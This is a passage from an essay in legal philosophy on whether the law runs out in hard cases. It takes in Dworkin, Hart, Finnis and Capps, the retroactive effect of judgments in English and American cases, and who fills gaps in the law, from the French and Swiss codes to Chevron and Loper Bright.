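Dworkin also thought it would be wrong for judges to make new law in hard cases. He argued that lawmaking belongs to officials whom voters can remove, and that a judge who makes new law punishes the loser for breaching a duty that did not exist when the loser acted.

Dworkin answered both objections by separating principle from policy. Suppose workmen carelessly cut a power company's cable, and a nearby factory has to stop production. A court could ask whether making the workmen's employer pay would be good for the economy. That is a question of policy, which Dworkin thought elected politicians should settle, because it involves trading some people's interests against others'. Or the court could ask whether the factory's owner has a right to compensation from those whose carelessness caused the loss. That is a question of principle, and a judge who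 doesn't need votes may be better placed to answer it. If the owner has that right, the employer already had the duty. Dworkin conceded that a statute would have given the employer clearer notice.

This answers the democratic objection only in part. In his New York Review essay "Taking Rights Seriously", Dworkin accepted that judges disagree about controversial moral issues and that a president may appoint judges who share his views. So voters have good reason to care which principles their judges favour, even if no judge ever relies on policy.

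### Whether principles run out

Hart points out in his postscript that principles can conflict and leave the judge to choose. He also uses *Riggs* against Dworkin. If a principle could defeat the rule that courts enforce valid wills, rules do not settle cases in the all-or-nothing way Dworkin described, and rules and principles differ only in degree.

Hart seems right that rules and principles differ only in degree, but Dworkin's later theory doesn't depend on a sharp distinction between them. Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, gives each principle the weight it has in the best justification of the law as a whole, so a conflict between two principles does not by itself leave a case open. Dworkin added that people often mistake uncertainty for indeterminacy. A doctor who cannot tell whether an X-ray shows a fracture should not report that the bone is neither broken nor whole. Likewise, a judge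 who cannot decide which side has the better case should not conclude that neither does. The claim that the law favours neither side is a further legal claim and needs its own argument.

The comparison with the X-ray assumes there is a fact to be uncertain about. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie doubted this in "The Third Theory of Law" (1977). Two theories might fit and justify the settled law equally well, and then nothing would make one of them the law. Mackie also denied that there are objective moral values. If he was right, which theory best justifies the law, and therefore what the law is, depends partly on the attitudes of the person judging. David Brink, in an American Philosophical Association newsletter, calls Hart's view of limited determinacy "very plausible" and treats disagreement about values as a challenge to Dworkin.

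Dworkin argued that a modern legal system contains so many statutes and decisions that an exact tie between the two sides of a case would be extremely rare. He objected that scepticism about values would also require us to give up saying that slavery is really unjust. But a sceptic like Mackie would accept that consequence, so the right-answer thesis is only as secure as the belief that some moral judgments are better than others.

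The legal philosopher John Finnis, who does believe in moral truth, objected to the thesis for a different reason. He argued that fit and justification have no common measure, so asking for the theory that does best on both is like asking for the shortest and most romantic novel. If one theory accounts for ninety out of a hundred precedents and another accounts for eighty but is morally more attractive, no calculation shows which is better. Finnis thought a judge can identify many wrong answers and still be left with more than one that is not wrong.

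For Dworkin, fit matters for a moral reason, because people have a claim to be treated as their neighbours were. Both tests therefore help to answer the question of how to see the community's legal record in its best light. This shared purpose does not supply a formula for weighing one test against the other, but people often compare things without one, as when they prefer a sound, plain house to a beautiful ruin. Finnis's argument shows that some hard cases may have no single answer. Dworkin's reply makes it plausible that many do have one, but it does not show that all do. Dworkin himself claimed only that ties are rare, and a judge who faced one would have to choose, as Hart said.

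### Capps on burdens of persuasion

The disagreement affects how American courts read statutes. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must not defer to a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, because every statute has "a single, best meaning". Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought that Congress's instructions sometimes run out, leaving only a choice of policy. Showalter argues in *The Supreme Court Versus the Construction Zone* that the Court has rejected her view.

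Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, gives the fullest recent defence of the Court's position, and does so without relying on Dworkin's view. He tentatively defends the claim that American law directs the judge to one outcome in all or nearly all cases, leaving aside the choice of remedy, such as a prison sentence, where several combinations of penalties might be equally good. Dworkin thought that moral principles necessarily help determine what the law is, whereas Capps accepts the positivist idea that law is ultimately a social practice and looks for the answers in that practice.

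His positive argument begins with judges who lost their posts or faced discipline after tossing coins to decide close questions. He asks what rule they broke if the law left those questions open. If a critic replies that they had a legal duty to choose the morally best outcome, then the law did direct them to an outcome, by way of morality. If morality gave no answer either, any choice would have been arbitrary, and tossing a coin was no worse than any other way of choosing.

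This argument is weaker than it looks. Alan Friess, a New York judge whom Capps mentions, tossed a coin to decide whether a pickpocket should spend 20 or 30 days in jail. Capps does not insist that sentencing questions have a single answer, so a judge can evidently break a rule by tossing a coin even where more than one answer may be lawful. A duty to hear both sides and give reasons would explain why Friess was disciplined. An appeal court needs those reasons to check the judge's work.

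Capps has a better argument about gaps. Imagine an ordinance that bans yellow houses and a house on the vague border between yellow and orange. Suppose that it is neither true nor false that the house is yellow. The town, which wants the court to act against the owner, has the burden of persuading it that the house is yellow. It cannot do so, and the law therefore requires the judge to rule for the owner. (On a rival theory of vagueness, on which it is both true and false that the house is yellow, the town would win.)

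Raz and others had replied that the line between clear and borderline cases is itself vague. On Capps's account, the burden also decides cases where that line is unclear. The owner wins unless it is true that the house is yellow, however many layers of vagueness there are. Critics also point out that the law may not make clear who bears the burden. Capps answers that the burden falls by default on whoever asks the court to do something, and that anyone who claims an exception must also persuade the court of it.

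Capps adds a reply to arguments like Finnis's. Suppose a court must weigh voters' convenience against a town's staffing problems. Polling hours from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. are clearly acceptable, and hours from 6:00 to 6:01 a.m. clearly are not. Capps thinks it plausible that the balance tips at some particular minute, even though nobody knows which. Such a precise boundary sounds odd, but anyone who prefers a middle zone, in which neither side outweighs the other, must explain two equally mysterious boundaries, one where the zone begins and one where it ends.

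Capps distinguishes hard law from indeterminate law with three instructions about numbers. If someone is told to pick any number from one to twenty, there is no right answer. If she is told to guess the number that a random generator picked, there is a right answer, but she has no way to work towards it. If she is told to give the number of squares that a full team of chess pieces occupies, the rules of chess lead her to sixteen. Capps thinks the law directs a judge only if it both fixes an answer and guides a competent person towards it, as the rules of chess do. In a hard case the guidance is faint, but he thinks a judge can always make at least a minimally educated guess.

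### The scooter in the park

Dworkin would deny that the law leaves the scooter case open. Suppose again that earlier courts had treated mopeds, but not bicycles, as vehicles. A principle that protects walkers from anything fast enough to hurt them justifies the moped ruling but fits badly with the bicycle ruling, since bicycles also knock people down. A concern for quiet and clean air fits both rulings and would let the scooter in. The principle that motors don't belong in places meant for walking also fits both, but it would exclude the scooter. The judge must decide which of these last two principles better justifies the bylaw, and Dworkin thinks that one of them does. Mackie's doubt is hard to dismiss here, because the stakes are small and the moral difference between the principles is slight.

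If the judge decides correctly, the ruling enforces a right or duty the rider already had. If the judge is mistaken, lower courts must still follow the ruling, and later judges must count it among the decisions their own theories have to fit. So even on Dworkin's view, a mistaken ruling can create a new legal norm for later cases.

Capps's rule about burdens would produce a winner without settling what "vehicle" means. The town wants the rider to pay, so it bears the burden, and it loses if it is neither true nor false that a scooter is a vehicle. If a hire company instead asks the court to declare that scooters are not vehicles, the company bears the burden and loses for the same reason. As Capps says, the law directs the judge to an outcome in each case. But a judge who goes further in the rider's case, and rules for all purposes that scooters are not vehicles, makes general law that the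 burden of persuasion did not require.

### What a citizen may do when the law is doubtful

If the law has an answer before any judge gives one, people outside the courts can find it too. Dworkin discussed what follows from this in *On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience* (1968), which became chapter 8 of *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He was writing about men who refused the Vietnam War draft, some of whom argued that it was unconstitutional.

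Dworkin thought that a person who doubts that a law is valid may act on her own reasonable view of it, even after the highest court has rejected that view. She need not obey just because the law might be valid, or start obeying once a court rules against her. She must give the court's ruling weight, because precedents can change the law, but her allegiance is to the law and not to any official's opinion of it. He wrote in The New York Review that "no judicial decision is necessarily the right decision". In 1940 the Supreme Court allowed schools to make children salute the flag, and in 1943 it decided that the Constitution forbade this. Dworkin found it hard to believe that Jehovah's Witnesses, who objected to the salute on religious grounds, had a duty in the meantime to act as though the first decision were right.

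He also thought such disobedience useful, because if everyone obeyed doubtful laws, courts would hear fewer challenges to them and fewer of the arguments against them. Dworkin therefore wanted prosecutors to be lenient, where they could, towards people who had acted on a reasonable view of the law. He did not propose immunity, and he thought the case for leniency much weaker where the law protects other people from injury, as with a rider who speeds past toddlers.

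Kelsen would agree that the rider acts at her own risk. Dworkin adds that even if she is wrong, she may not deserve blame. In "Taking Rights Seriously" he observed that a captured soldier does nothing wrong by trying to escape, although his captors do nothing wrong by stopping him. Similarly, a rider who has thought carefully about the bylaw and misread it may do nothing wrong by riding in, and the warden does nothing wrong by ordering her out.

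## What the retroactive effect of judgments shows

A judgment has retroactive effect when courts apply its rule to events that happened before the judgment, as courts in England and the United States ordinarily do. Suppose the judge rules in October that scooters are vehicles, and in November a lower court hears a second rider's challenge to a penalty notice for a ride in July. The rider will lose, because the court has to apply the October ruling to the July ride. If the council had instead amended its bylaw in October to mention scooters, the amendment would normally have covered only later rides.

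This difference between judgments and statutes seems to support the declaratory theory, but it is much weaker evidence if courts also have practical reasons for applying their rulings to the past. If judges report existing law, the second rider broke the bylaw in July and the court merely holds him to it, but if they make law, he must pay under a rule that did not exist when he rode. Bentham was criticizing this unfairness when he compared judge-made law to training a dog by beating it, and Dworkin made it one of his two objections to judicial lawmaking.

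In *National Westminster Bank Plc v Spectrum Plus Ltd and Others* (2005), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Nicholls explained that judgments have retroactive effect because courts ordinarily decide the legal consequences of past events, and later courts follow their rulings on points of law. His example was the case of the snail in the ginger beer. When Mr Stevenson bottled the drink, lawyers may generally have thought that he owed nothing to a stranger who fell ill from it. The House decided otherwise in 1932, and its ruling applied to him and to everyone whose case came to court afterwards, even if the events in that case happened before the ruling. The court could hardly avoid the effect on Mr Stevenson, since it had to decide his case under some rule, but courts have more choice about the effect on everyone else.

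### Money paid under a void contract

The leading English case on the subject is *Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council* (1998). Kleinwort Benson, a bank, had made interest rate swaps with several councils. In a swap, two parties pay each other interest on the same notional sum, one at a fixed rate and the other at the market rate. Hales's *Law of restitution* notes that both sides had believed the contracts were binding. But in 1991 the House of Lords held in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* that councils had no power to make such contracts, so the swaps had been void from the start.

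The bank wanted its money back, but it had made some of the payments more than six years before it sued. O'Hanlon (1998), in *Wednesday Law Report*, explains how it tried to avoid the time limit. Under the Limitation Act 1980, a person who sues for relief from a mistake has six years from when she discovered the mistake, or could reasonably have discovered it. But a rule dating from 1802 generally prevented people from recovering money paid because of a mistake about the law. The bank therefore had to persuade the House of Lords to abandon that rule, and also to accept that the bank had been mistaken when it paid.

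The councils did not defend the old rule but argued that someone who pays in line with a settled understanding of the law makes no mistake, even if a court later changes the law. The bank accepted this but replied that the law on swaps had never been settled. The House went further than the bank had asked and held, by three votes to two, that it made no difference whether the law had been settled.

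Lord Goff, for the majority, regarded the declaratory theory in its historical form as a fiction, because there is no ideal common law for judges to reveal. But he kept its main consequence, that judgments have retrospective effect, which he thought "an inevitable attribute of judicial decision-making", as the UK Supreme Court recounted in *Test Claimants in the Franked Investment Income Group Litigation* (2020). It followed that the bank had been mistaken when it paid, even if it had understood the law correctly at the time. Lord Hoffmann, who agreed with the result, called this a "deemed" mistake.

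Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting, also rejected the theory. He called it, in Lord Reid's phrase, a fairy tale that nobody believed any longer, and said that judges make and change the law. He accepted that their decisions still had retrospective effect, but he thought that this could not "falsify history". If the contracts were valid under settled law when the bank made a payment, its belief that they were valid was true, and a later judgment could not turn that belief into a mistake.

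Lord Browne-Wilkinson was right about beliefs if the law had been settled the other way, but it is doubtful that the law on swaps had been. *Hazell* decided what powers a statute gave councils, and no court had ruled on the point before that litigation began. If the House read the statute correctly, the councils never had the power and the bank made an ordinary mistake. Lord Goff needed a "deemed" mistake only for other cases, such as those in which a court overrules a clear precedent that people had relied on.

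The decision was retroactive in a second way. When the bank made its payments, English law gave no general right to recover money paid under a mistake of law, and the House created that right for payments already made. The public lecture *Constitutionalism and Private Law* (University of Cambridge, 2015) asks why the judges did not leave the change to Parliament, since the Law Commission had recommended legislation. Lord Browne-Wilkinson would have left it to Parliament. He feared that whenever a higher court changed the law, everyone who had paid under the old rule, however long ago, would have six years to sue.

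### When a mistake comes into existence

The fiction caused trouble for courts deciding when somebody could have discovered a "deemed" mistake. In *Deutsche Morgan Grenfell* (2006), a company sought compensation for paying tax earlier than it should have. The European Court of Justice had held in 2001 that the tax rules breached European law. Lord Hoffmann said the company could not have discovered the truth before then, "because the truth did not yet exist". Yet the company could sue only if it had already been mistaken when it paid.

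In the 2020 case, the UK Supreme Court called the result illogical. The mistake was treated as existing at the time of payment, which gave the company a claim, but the time limit treated it as existing only from the judgment. The period for starting a claim therefore could not begin until the claimant had won. The majority held instead that time runs from when a claimant could have recognised that she had a worthwhile claim. They pointed out that judges rarely surprise the legal world, because practitioners, scholars and judges usually develop a new view together before any court adopts it.

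The court asked whether the law had changed in 1990, when a 1977 precedent was held to have been "wrongly decided", or had really been different all along. It did not decide whether judges make law, but observed that any line between real and deemed mistakes would depend on a theory of what law is. Hedley (1998), in *Kleinwort Benson*, had made much the same point a week after the original judgment, against a fellow academic who thought one could call the bank mistaken without taking a view on the declaratory theory. The decision in *Kleinwort Benson* is poor evidence for that theory, because Lord Goff and Lord Browne-Wilkinson both rejected it while accepting retroactive effect.

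### The American experiment

Lord Goff called retroactive effect inevitable, but American courts had already experimented with prospective overruling, in which a court adopts a new rule for later events and continues to apply the old rule to earlier ones.

The US Supreme Court allowed state courts to overrule a precedent for future cases only in *Great Northern Railway Co. v. Sunburst Oil & Refining Co.* (1932). Montana's highest court had ruled in 1921 that the railway rates approved by a state commission were provisional, so shippers could recover the excess if the commission later found a rate too high. Sunburst shipped petroleum distillate at a rate that assumed a weight of 7.4 pounds per gallon, but the true weight was no more than 6.6. The commission agreed that the rate was excessive, and Sunburst sued for the difference. The Montana court then said that its 1921 ruling was wrong and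 that it would not follow the ruling in future. But it still applied the ruling to Sunburst's shipments, because people had relied on it, and ordered the railway to pay.

The railway argued that the US Constitution forbade a court to reject a precedent and still apply it in the same case. Cardozo, writing for the Supreme Court, replied that the Constitution "has no voice upon the subject". A state could treat an overruled decision as law for transactions made while it stood, or it could keep to the "ancient dogma" that the law had "a Platonic or ideal existence" before any judge declared it. Cardozo thought the choice might depend on the legal philosophy of the state's judges. If so, a court's practice of applying its rulings retroactively may show what its judges believe about law, but it cannot show that they are right.

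Cardozo also remarked that the Montana court's announcement about future shipments was a prophecy, which might or might not come true. Purely prospective rulings are weak in this way because the new rule does not affect who wins the case, so a later court could treat it as a passing remark. A court that insists the remark is binding comes close to legislating.

In *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), the Supreme Court adopted a similar approach to its own constitutional rulings. Four years earlier it had forbidden state courts to convict people on evidence from illegal searches. Linkletter's burglary conviction in Louisiana had become final before that ruling, and he asked the Court to apply it to his case. The Court compared Blackstone's view of overruled decisions with Austin's and concluded that the Constitution neither required nor prohibited retroactive effect. It then weighed the purpose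 of the new rule, the states' reliance on the old one and the burden of reopening old cases, and ruled against Linkletter. The new rule was meant to deter illegal searches, and releasing him could not deter a search the police had already carried out.

Over the next two decades, the Court sometimes applied a new rule to the defendant in whose case it announced the rule, but not to others whose trials had the same defect. It gave up this approach in criminal cases in *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987). Griffith's appeal was still pending when the Court made it easier for defendants to prove that a prosecutor had excluded jurors because of their race. The Court held that a new rule for criminal prosecutions applies to every case that is not yet final. It reasoned that judges decide cases and do not legislate, and that it is unfair to give only one of many defendants in the same position the benefit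 of a new rule.

In the civil case *James B. Beam Distilling Co. v. Georgia* (1991), a distiller sought a refund of a discriminatory tax on imported alcohol, relying on an earlier decision against a similar tax in Hawaii. The Court held that because it had applied the earlier decision to the parties in that case, it had to apply it to the distiller too, but the justices could not agree on why. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing separately, acknowledged that judges make law, but said they make it "as though they were 'finding' it". He thought this restrained them, because a judge who must upset past transactions to change a rule will be slower to change it.

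Finally, in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), retired federal employees claimed refunds of a state tax on their pensions. The Court held that once it has applied a rule of federal law to the parties before it, every court must apply that rule in all cases still open, whenever the events took place. State courts kept the freedom that *Sunburst* gave them, but only over state law.

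In *Griffith* the Court justified retroactive effect by equal treatment, while Scalia supported it as a restraint on judges who he accepted were making law. Both reasons apply even if the rule was new on the day of the judgment, so this return to retroactive effect is not a return to Blackstone.

### Banks that relied on a precedent

English judges have mostly refused to overrule prospectively, even those who rejected the declaratory theory. Lord Reid mocked the theory as a fairy tale in his 1972 lecture. Yet in a case reported in 1970, he held that if the House of Lords found a rule to be wrong, "we must decide that it always has been wrong". He admitted that this meant many owners of compulsorily purchased land had received too little compensation.

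*Spectrum Plus* gave the House a strong reason to reconsider. A bank had lent money to a company and taken a charge, a form of security, over the debts that customers owed the company. In 1979 a High Court judge had held that similar wording created a "fixed" charge, which put the bank ahead of certain other creditors if the borrower failed. According to CMS's *Spectrum Plus*, a law firm's note on the case, banks had relied on that decision in drafting their standard contracts for 25 years. The House held that the 1979 decision was wrong and that the charge was only "floating". The bank had argued that if the House took this view, it should overrule the decision for future transactions only.

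The House of Lords considered several ways of limiting a ruling's retroactive effect. A purely prospective ruling would govern only events after the judgment. A selective one would also cover the parties to the case, or everyone with a case already pending. Lord Nicholls also mentioned a proposal to let the European Court of Justice delay a ruling's effect until a government had had time to pass new legislation. The House refused to rule out prospective overruling, but it declined to use it for the bank.

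Courts can also soften a retroactive ruling by limiting its remedies. O'Dell (2005), in *Change of Position; not Prospective Overruling*, drew attention to Lord Nicholls's discussion of *Murphy v Attorney General* (1982), in which the Irish Supreme Court held that certain tax provisions had been void from the start but restricted repayment of money the state had already collected. So a court can hold that the law was always different without giving everyone what they would have had under it.

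### Fair notice in criminal law

A judgment's retroactive effect is hardest to defend when the judgment sends someone to prison. People are entitled to fair notice, meaning a reasonable chance to find out what the law forbids before they act. As Mance puts it, the law must be certain when a person has to act by reference to it.

*R v R* (1991) tested this principle in England. Matthew Hale, the early declaratory theorist, had written that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because by marrying she had given consent she could not withdraw. In 1989 a man tried to rape his wife at her parents' house, where she had gone after leaving him. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for attempted rape. Lord Keith said that the common law could evolve as society changed and that it no longer included Hale's exemption. The Court of Appeal had earlier said that it was removing a fiction,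 not creating an offence.

This husband and another, who had raped his wife in 1990, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their convictions breached the European Convention, which forbids convicting someone for an act that was not an offence at the time. In *SW v United Kingdom* (1995) and its companion case, the court rejected both complaints. It held that judges may develop the criminal law if the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. English courts had been adding exceptions to the husband's immunity for decades, so its end was foreseeable, and forcing intercourse on a wife plainly belonged to the essence of rape.

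The US Supreme Court had applied a similar test in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964). In 1960 two Black students sat down in a drugstore restaurant in South Carolina that refused to serve Black people, and stayed after the manager asked them to leave. The state's trespass statute prohibited entering land after receiving notice to keep out. The students had received no such notice, but the state court read the statute as also covering people who refuse to leave. The Supreme Court set aside their convictions because that reading was "unexpected and indefensible" in light of the earlier law.

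The defendant in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001) had stabbed a man who died about fifteen months later. Under an old common-law rule, a killing was murder only if the victim died within a year and a day. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule and upheld his murder conviction. The US Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to four, reasoning that medicine had made the rule obsolete, that most other states that considered it had abolished it, and that no Tennessee court had ever relied on it to decide a murder case.

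Scalia dissented because he thought Rogers had no real warning that the court would remove an element of murder after the event. He added that judges claimed no such power when the Constitution was framed. They could reject an earlier decision as a misstatement of the law, but the Tennessee court had treated the old rule as law and then abolished it.

The foreseeability test fits either view about where law comes from. It seems to count against the declaratory theory, because the European Court need not have asked whether anyone could have foreseen the end of the husband's immunity if that immunity had never been law. The court also described the process as judicial lawmaking. But a declaratory theorist can reply that it is unfair to punish people under law they cannot discover, even if it already exists, just as it would be if a parliament passed a criminal statute and hid the only copy.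 *Rogers* is harder to reconcile with the declaratory theory, because the state court did not claim to be correcting an old mistake.

English courts can also develop criminal law without convicting the person whose case raised the point. *The Courts' Development of the Criminal Law and the Role of Declarations* describes a procedure that allows the Attorney General to refer a point of law to the Court of Appeal after an acquittal. The House of Lords used it to rule that a child who is born alive and then dies of an injury suffered in the womb can be a victim of manslaughter. Such rulings are prospective in that they leave the acquittal in place, but they may still be applied to someone who caused a similar injury before the ruling and is tried after it.

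### Whether the fiction is necessary

*The Declaratory Fiction*, an article in the *King's Law Journal*, argues that modern judges say they reject the declaratory theory but still follow it in practice, because they admit to changing the law and then apply the change as if the law had always been that way. Lord Reid's two remarks illustrate this inconsistency. The article examines cases on tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) and unjust enrichment (claims like the bank's) whose outcome depended on retroactive effect. It defends the theory as "a necessary and benign legal fiction" and expands it into a "Dual Model of Law" to reconcile it with judicial lawmaking.

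The argument that the fiction is necessary is strongest for claims like Kleinwort Benson's. If a court changes settled law and still wants to return earlier payments on the ground of mistake, it has to pretend that the payer was wrong at the time. But it could avoid this by returning the money on another ground or by leaving old payments alone. Other claims don't require the fiction, because a court can say openly that its rule is new and still apply it to earlier events. It might do so to treat people equally, or because few people would pay for a lawsuit that could help only future litigants.

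Whether the fiction is harmless depends on who relied on the old rule. Mr Stevenson presumably did not rely on the earlier cases when deciding how carefully to bottle his ginger beer. The banks in *Spectrum Plus* did draft their contracts around a precedent, and they lost the priority they had bargained for when the court overruled it. Judges may also weigh such losses less carefully if they tell themselves that the law has not changed.

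### Four explanations of the same cases

Declaratory theorists can easily explain *Hazell*, because the councils' powers depended on a statute already in force. They can explain *R v R* by saying either that Hale misreported the law or that custom had changed before 1989. Prospective overruling is harder for them to explain, because a judge whose only job is to find the law has no obvious authority to apply a rule she believes was never law. Stephen Sachs's distinction between law and its authoritative settlement helps, because a court could protect people who relied on an earlier settlement without saying that settlement was correct.

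Dworkin would say that a correct ruling enforces rights the parties already had, so applying it to earlier events takes nothing from the loser. He could treat fair notice as one of the principles that judges must weigh, which would explain why the students in *Bouie* had a right to go free. But his answer to the fairness objection works only if the ruling is correct. If a court misreads the law and later courts follow the mistake, the first court has imposed a duty that nobody had at the time of the conduct.

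Cardozo expected judges to apply new law to old events and thought that this usually did little harm. In his Yale lectures he observed that people have no rule to rely on where no court has declared one, and that courts tend to withhold retroactive effect when the hardship would be great. *Sunburst* allowed state judges to do that. His view fits the cases as a whole better than the declaratory theory, because it explains why courts have treated retroactive effect as something they can limit. But it is less comforting to the loser, who may have to pay under a rule the court has just made.

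For Kelsen, every judgment, including one imposing the £50 penalty under a clear bylaw, comes after the conduct it concerns, so timing alone cannot distinguish making law from applying it. How far back a new general norm reaches depends on what higher law authorises. Cardozo's holding that each state may decide this for itself fits Kelsen's account closely. The theory does not show which choice is fair, which Kelsen would have regarded as a political question.

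The second scooter rider has a weaker complaint than the banks in *Spectrum Plus*. No court had told him that scooters were allowed, and if earlier courts had treated mopeds as vehicles, he could have foreseen that a judge might treat scooters the same way. He could equally have foreseen the opposite ruling, because those courts had allowed bicycles. If the law left the question open, even the most careful lawyer could only have told him in July that he was taking a risk.

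## Who is authorised to fill a gap in the law

On Kelsen's theory, when the law allows more than one interpretation, an official's choice between them becomes law because of the office they hold, regardless of how well they reasoned. But holding the office may not be enough. A judge who signs an order without reading it holds the right office, yet it is doubtful that she has chosen anything.

Blackstone objected to judicial lawmaking partly because he thought nobody had delegated to judges the power to pronounce new law. Legal systems differ in whom they authorise to fill gaps, so whether he was right depends on the system.

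### The French and Swiss codes

In 1790 France's revolutionary legislature told judges to refer doubtful points of law back to it. But under Article 4 of the Civil Code of 1804, as translated in Petroff Law Firm's *Article 4 of the French Civil Code*, judges may face prosecution for refusing to decide a case on the "pretext" that the law is silent, obscure or inadequate. Article 5, as translated in the firm's *Article 5 of the French Civil Code*, forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide cases. The high courts of the old monarchy had issued such rules, and the revolutionaries did not want courts to do so again.

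Together, the two articles require judges to make law for individual cases but forbid them to make general law, at least if the law is sometimes silent. A French judge hearing the scooter case would have to rule for the rider or the town, but could not declare that scooters are vehicles in every park. The word "pretext" in Article 4 leaves open whether the law is ever silent, so someone who believes every case has a single right answer could read the article as a warning to lazy judges.

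In practice, French courts have more influence than Article 5 suggests. Precedents do not formally bind them, and according to Georgetown Law Library's *French Legal Research Guide*, two French cases on the same topic could have very different outcomes. But in *Jand'heur* (1930), a case about a girl hit by a lorry, France's highest civil court held that whoever has custody of a thing is liable for the harm it does, even without proof of fault. It based this on a phrase in the Code that the drafters probably meant only to introduce specific rules about such things as animals and buildings. Lower courts followed the ruling, knowing that the high court could quash a contrary judgment, and it shaped French accident law for decades. The court had no authority to issue a general norm, but its ruling had much the same effect because it was likely to decide later cases the same way.

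Cardozo admired Article 1 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), which openly authorises judges to fill gaps in the law. If no statute or custom covers the point, the judge must decide as a legislator would, but also follow established doctrine and case law. The judge must therefore think of a rule that would suit other cases too, even though the judgment settles only this one.

The Swiss article therefore specifies both who may fill the gap and how they must do it. A judge who filled it by tossing a coin would have the power to decide the case but would not be using that power as the article requires.

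### Chevron and the power of agencies

In the United States, the main dispute has been over whether courts or government agencies should decide what unclear statutes mean. For example, the Clean Air Act required permits for building or modifying "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed states to treat a whole plant as one source, so that a factory could install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists argued that each machine was a source.

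In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an agency's reading of a statute under a two-step test. A court first used all the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If Congress had, its answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it, even if the court would have read it differently. The Court later explained this deference as a presumption that when Congress left an ambiguity in such a statute, it wanted the agency to resolve it.

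*Chevron* made it unusually important which institution was interpreting a statute. An agency could change its reading of the same statutory text when a new president took office, and courts had to accept the new reading too if it was reasonable. In *Brand X* (2005), the Court held that an agency could adopt a reading that a court had already rejected, unless that court had said the statute was unambiguous. The agency's power was much like the one Kelsen gave to officials within a norm's frame, with courts keeping the agency inside that frame.

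### The argument from the best reading

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that could make them pay for observers on their boats, and the lower courts had upheld it by deferring to the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relied first on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs courts reviewing agency action to "decide all relevant questions of law". The Act requires courts to defer to agencies on facts and policy but does not mention deference on law.

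Roberts also denied that ambiguity is a form of delegation. Congress may leave a question open because it could not answer it or never thought of it, and neither shows that it wanted an agency to decide. Courts often face ambiguous statutes that no agency administers, and they use every available tool to find the best reading rather than stopping at a list of permissible ones. Roberts thought that bringing in an agency could not change what the statute meant. He concluded that an agency's reading is not permissible if it is not the best.

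He added that *Chevron* had never worked well because judges disagreed about how unclear a statute had to be before they deferred to the agency, with some seeing ambiguity everywhere and others almost never finding it.

The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) calls the idea that every statute has a single best reading the most important premise in the majority's reasoning. It is also the hardest to defend. When no agency is involved, a court still has to choose a reading because it must decide for one side, as a French judge must under Article 4, but its choice does not show that the statute already had that meaning. Roberts described the best reading as the one the court would have reached if no agency were involved, and Kelsen could have accepted that description without believing that legal questions have right answers.

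The majority's argument from the 1946 Act does not need the premise that open legal questions already have answers, because Congress can give courts final authority to decide those questions even if they don't.

### Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan thought that in some statutes Congress had not fixed a single best meaning in any real sense, and that the only question left was who should choose one. One statute she cited required federal agencies to provide for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" at the Grand Canyon, where tourist aircraft were noisy. Someone had to decide how much noise was too much, over how much of the park and for how many hours a day. Another statute protected any "distinct" population of an endangered species, and officials had to decide whether Washington State's western gray squirrels were distinct because they lived apart from the others, although their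 genes were much the same.

In her dissent, Kagan gave three reasons why Congress would usually want an agency to choose. Agencies employ scientists and other specialists, they know how a complicated programme works as a whole, and they answer to a president whom voters can remove. Congress's drafters also knew about *Chevron*, and Congress could have rejected it. Kagan wrote that she knew of only two statutes in forty years that had told courts not to defer. She accused the majority of taking for itself the power to decide every open question of regulatory law.

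Kagan's examples are strong evidence against the premise that every statute has a single best reading. It is hard to believe that the words "substantial restoration" already specified a number of flights. But the examples do not show that the agency should have final authority, since Congress might prefer judges to settle even open questions. Conversely, even if every statute did have one best reading, Congress could make an agency's view of it final, like the scorer's rulings in Hart's game. How determinate the law is and who has authority to settle it are separate questions, which both opinions tend to conflate.

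### What remains of delegation

Under the majority's ruling, Congress may still give agencies choices. Some statutes expressly give an agency the authority to define a term. For example, federal wage law exempts certain workers who provide "companionship services" and leaves the definition to the Secretary of Labor. Others use words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that leave room for judgment. In either case, the best reading of the statute may be that the agency has discretion. The court must then determine the limits of the delegated power and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.

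*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give agencies discretion, so the law they apply can be indeterminate. If Congress tells an agency to adopt "appropriate" limits on a pollutant, several limits may be lawful, and no court can find a single correct one by reading the statute. Ambiguity used to be enough for a court to treat an open question as the agency's to answer, but now the statute must confer discretion. Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* quotes a panellist who says that a general power to make rules is not sufficient by itself.

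The majority also left earlier decisions standing, including the holding in *Chevron* that the agency could treat a whole plant as a single source. In 1984 the Court upheld that reading of the Clean Air Act as permissible, without deciding that it was the best. The reading remains lawful, although the Court now says that only the best reading is permissible. The authority of the court that upheld it explains this better than anything in the Act does.

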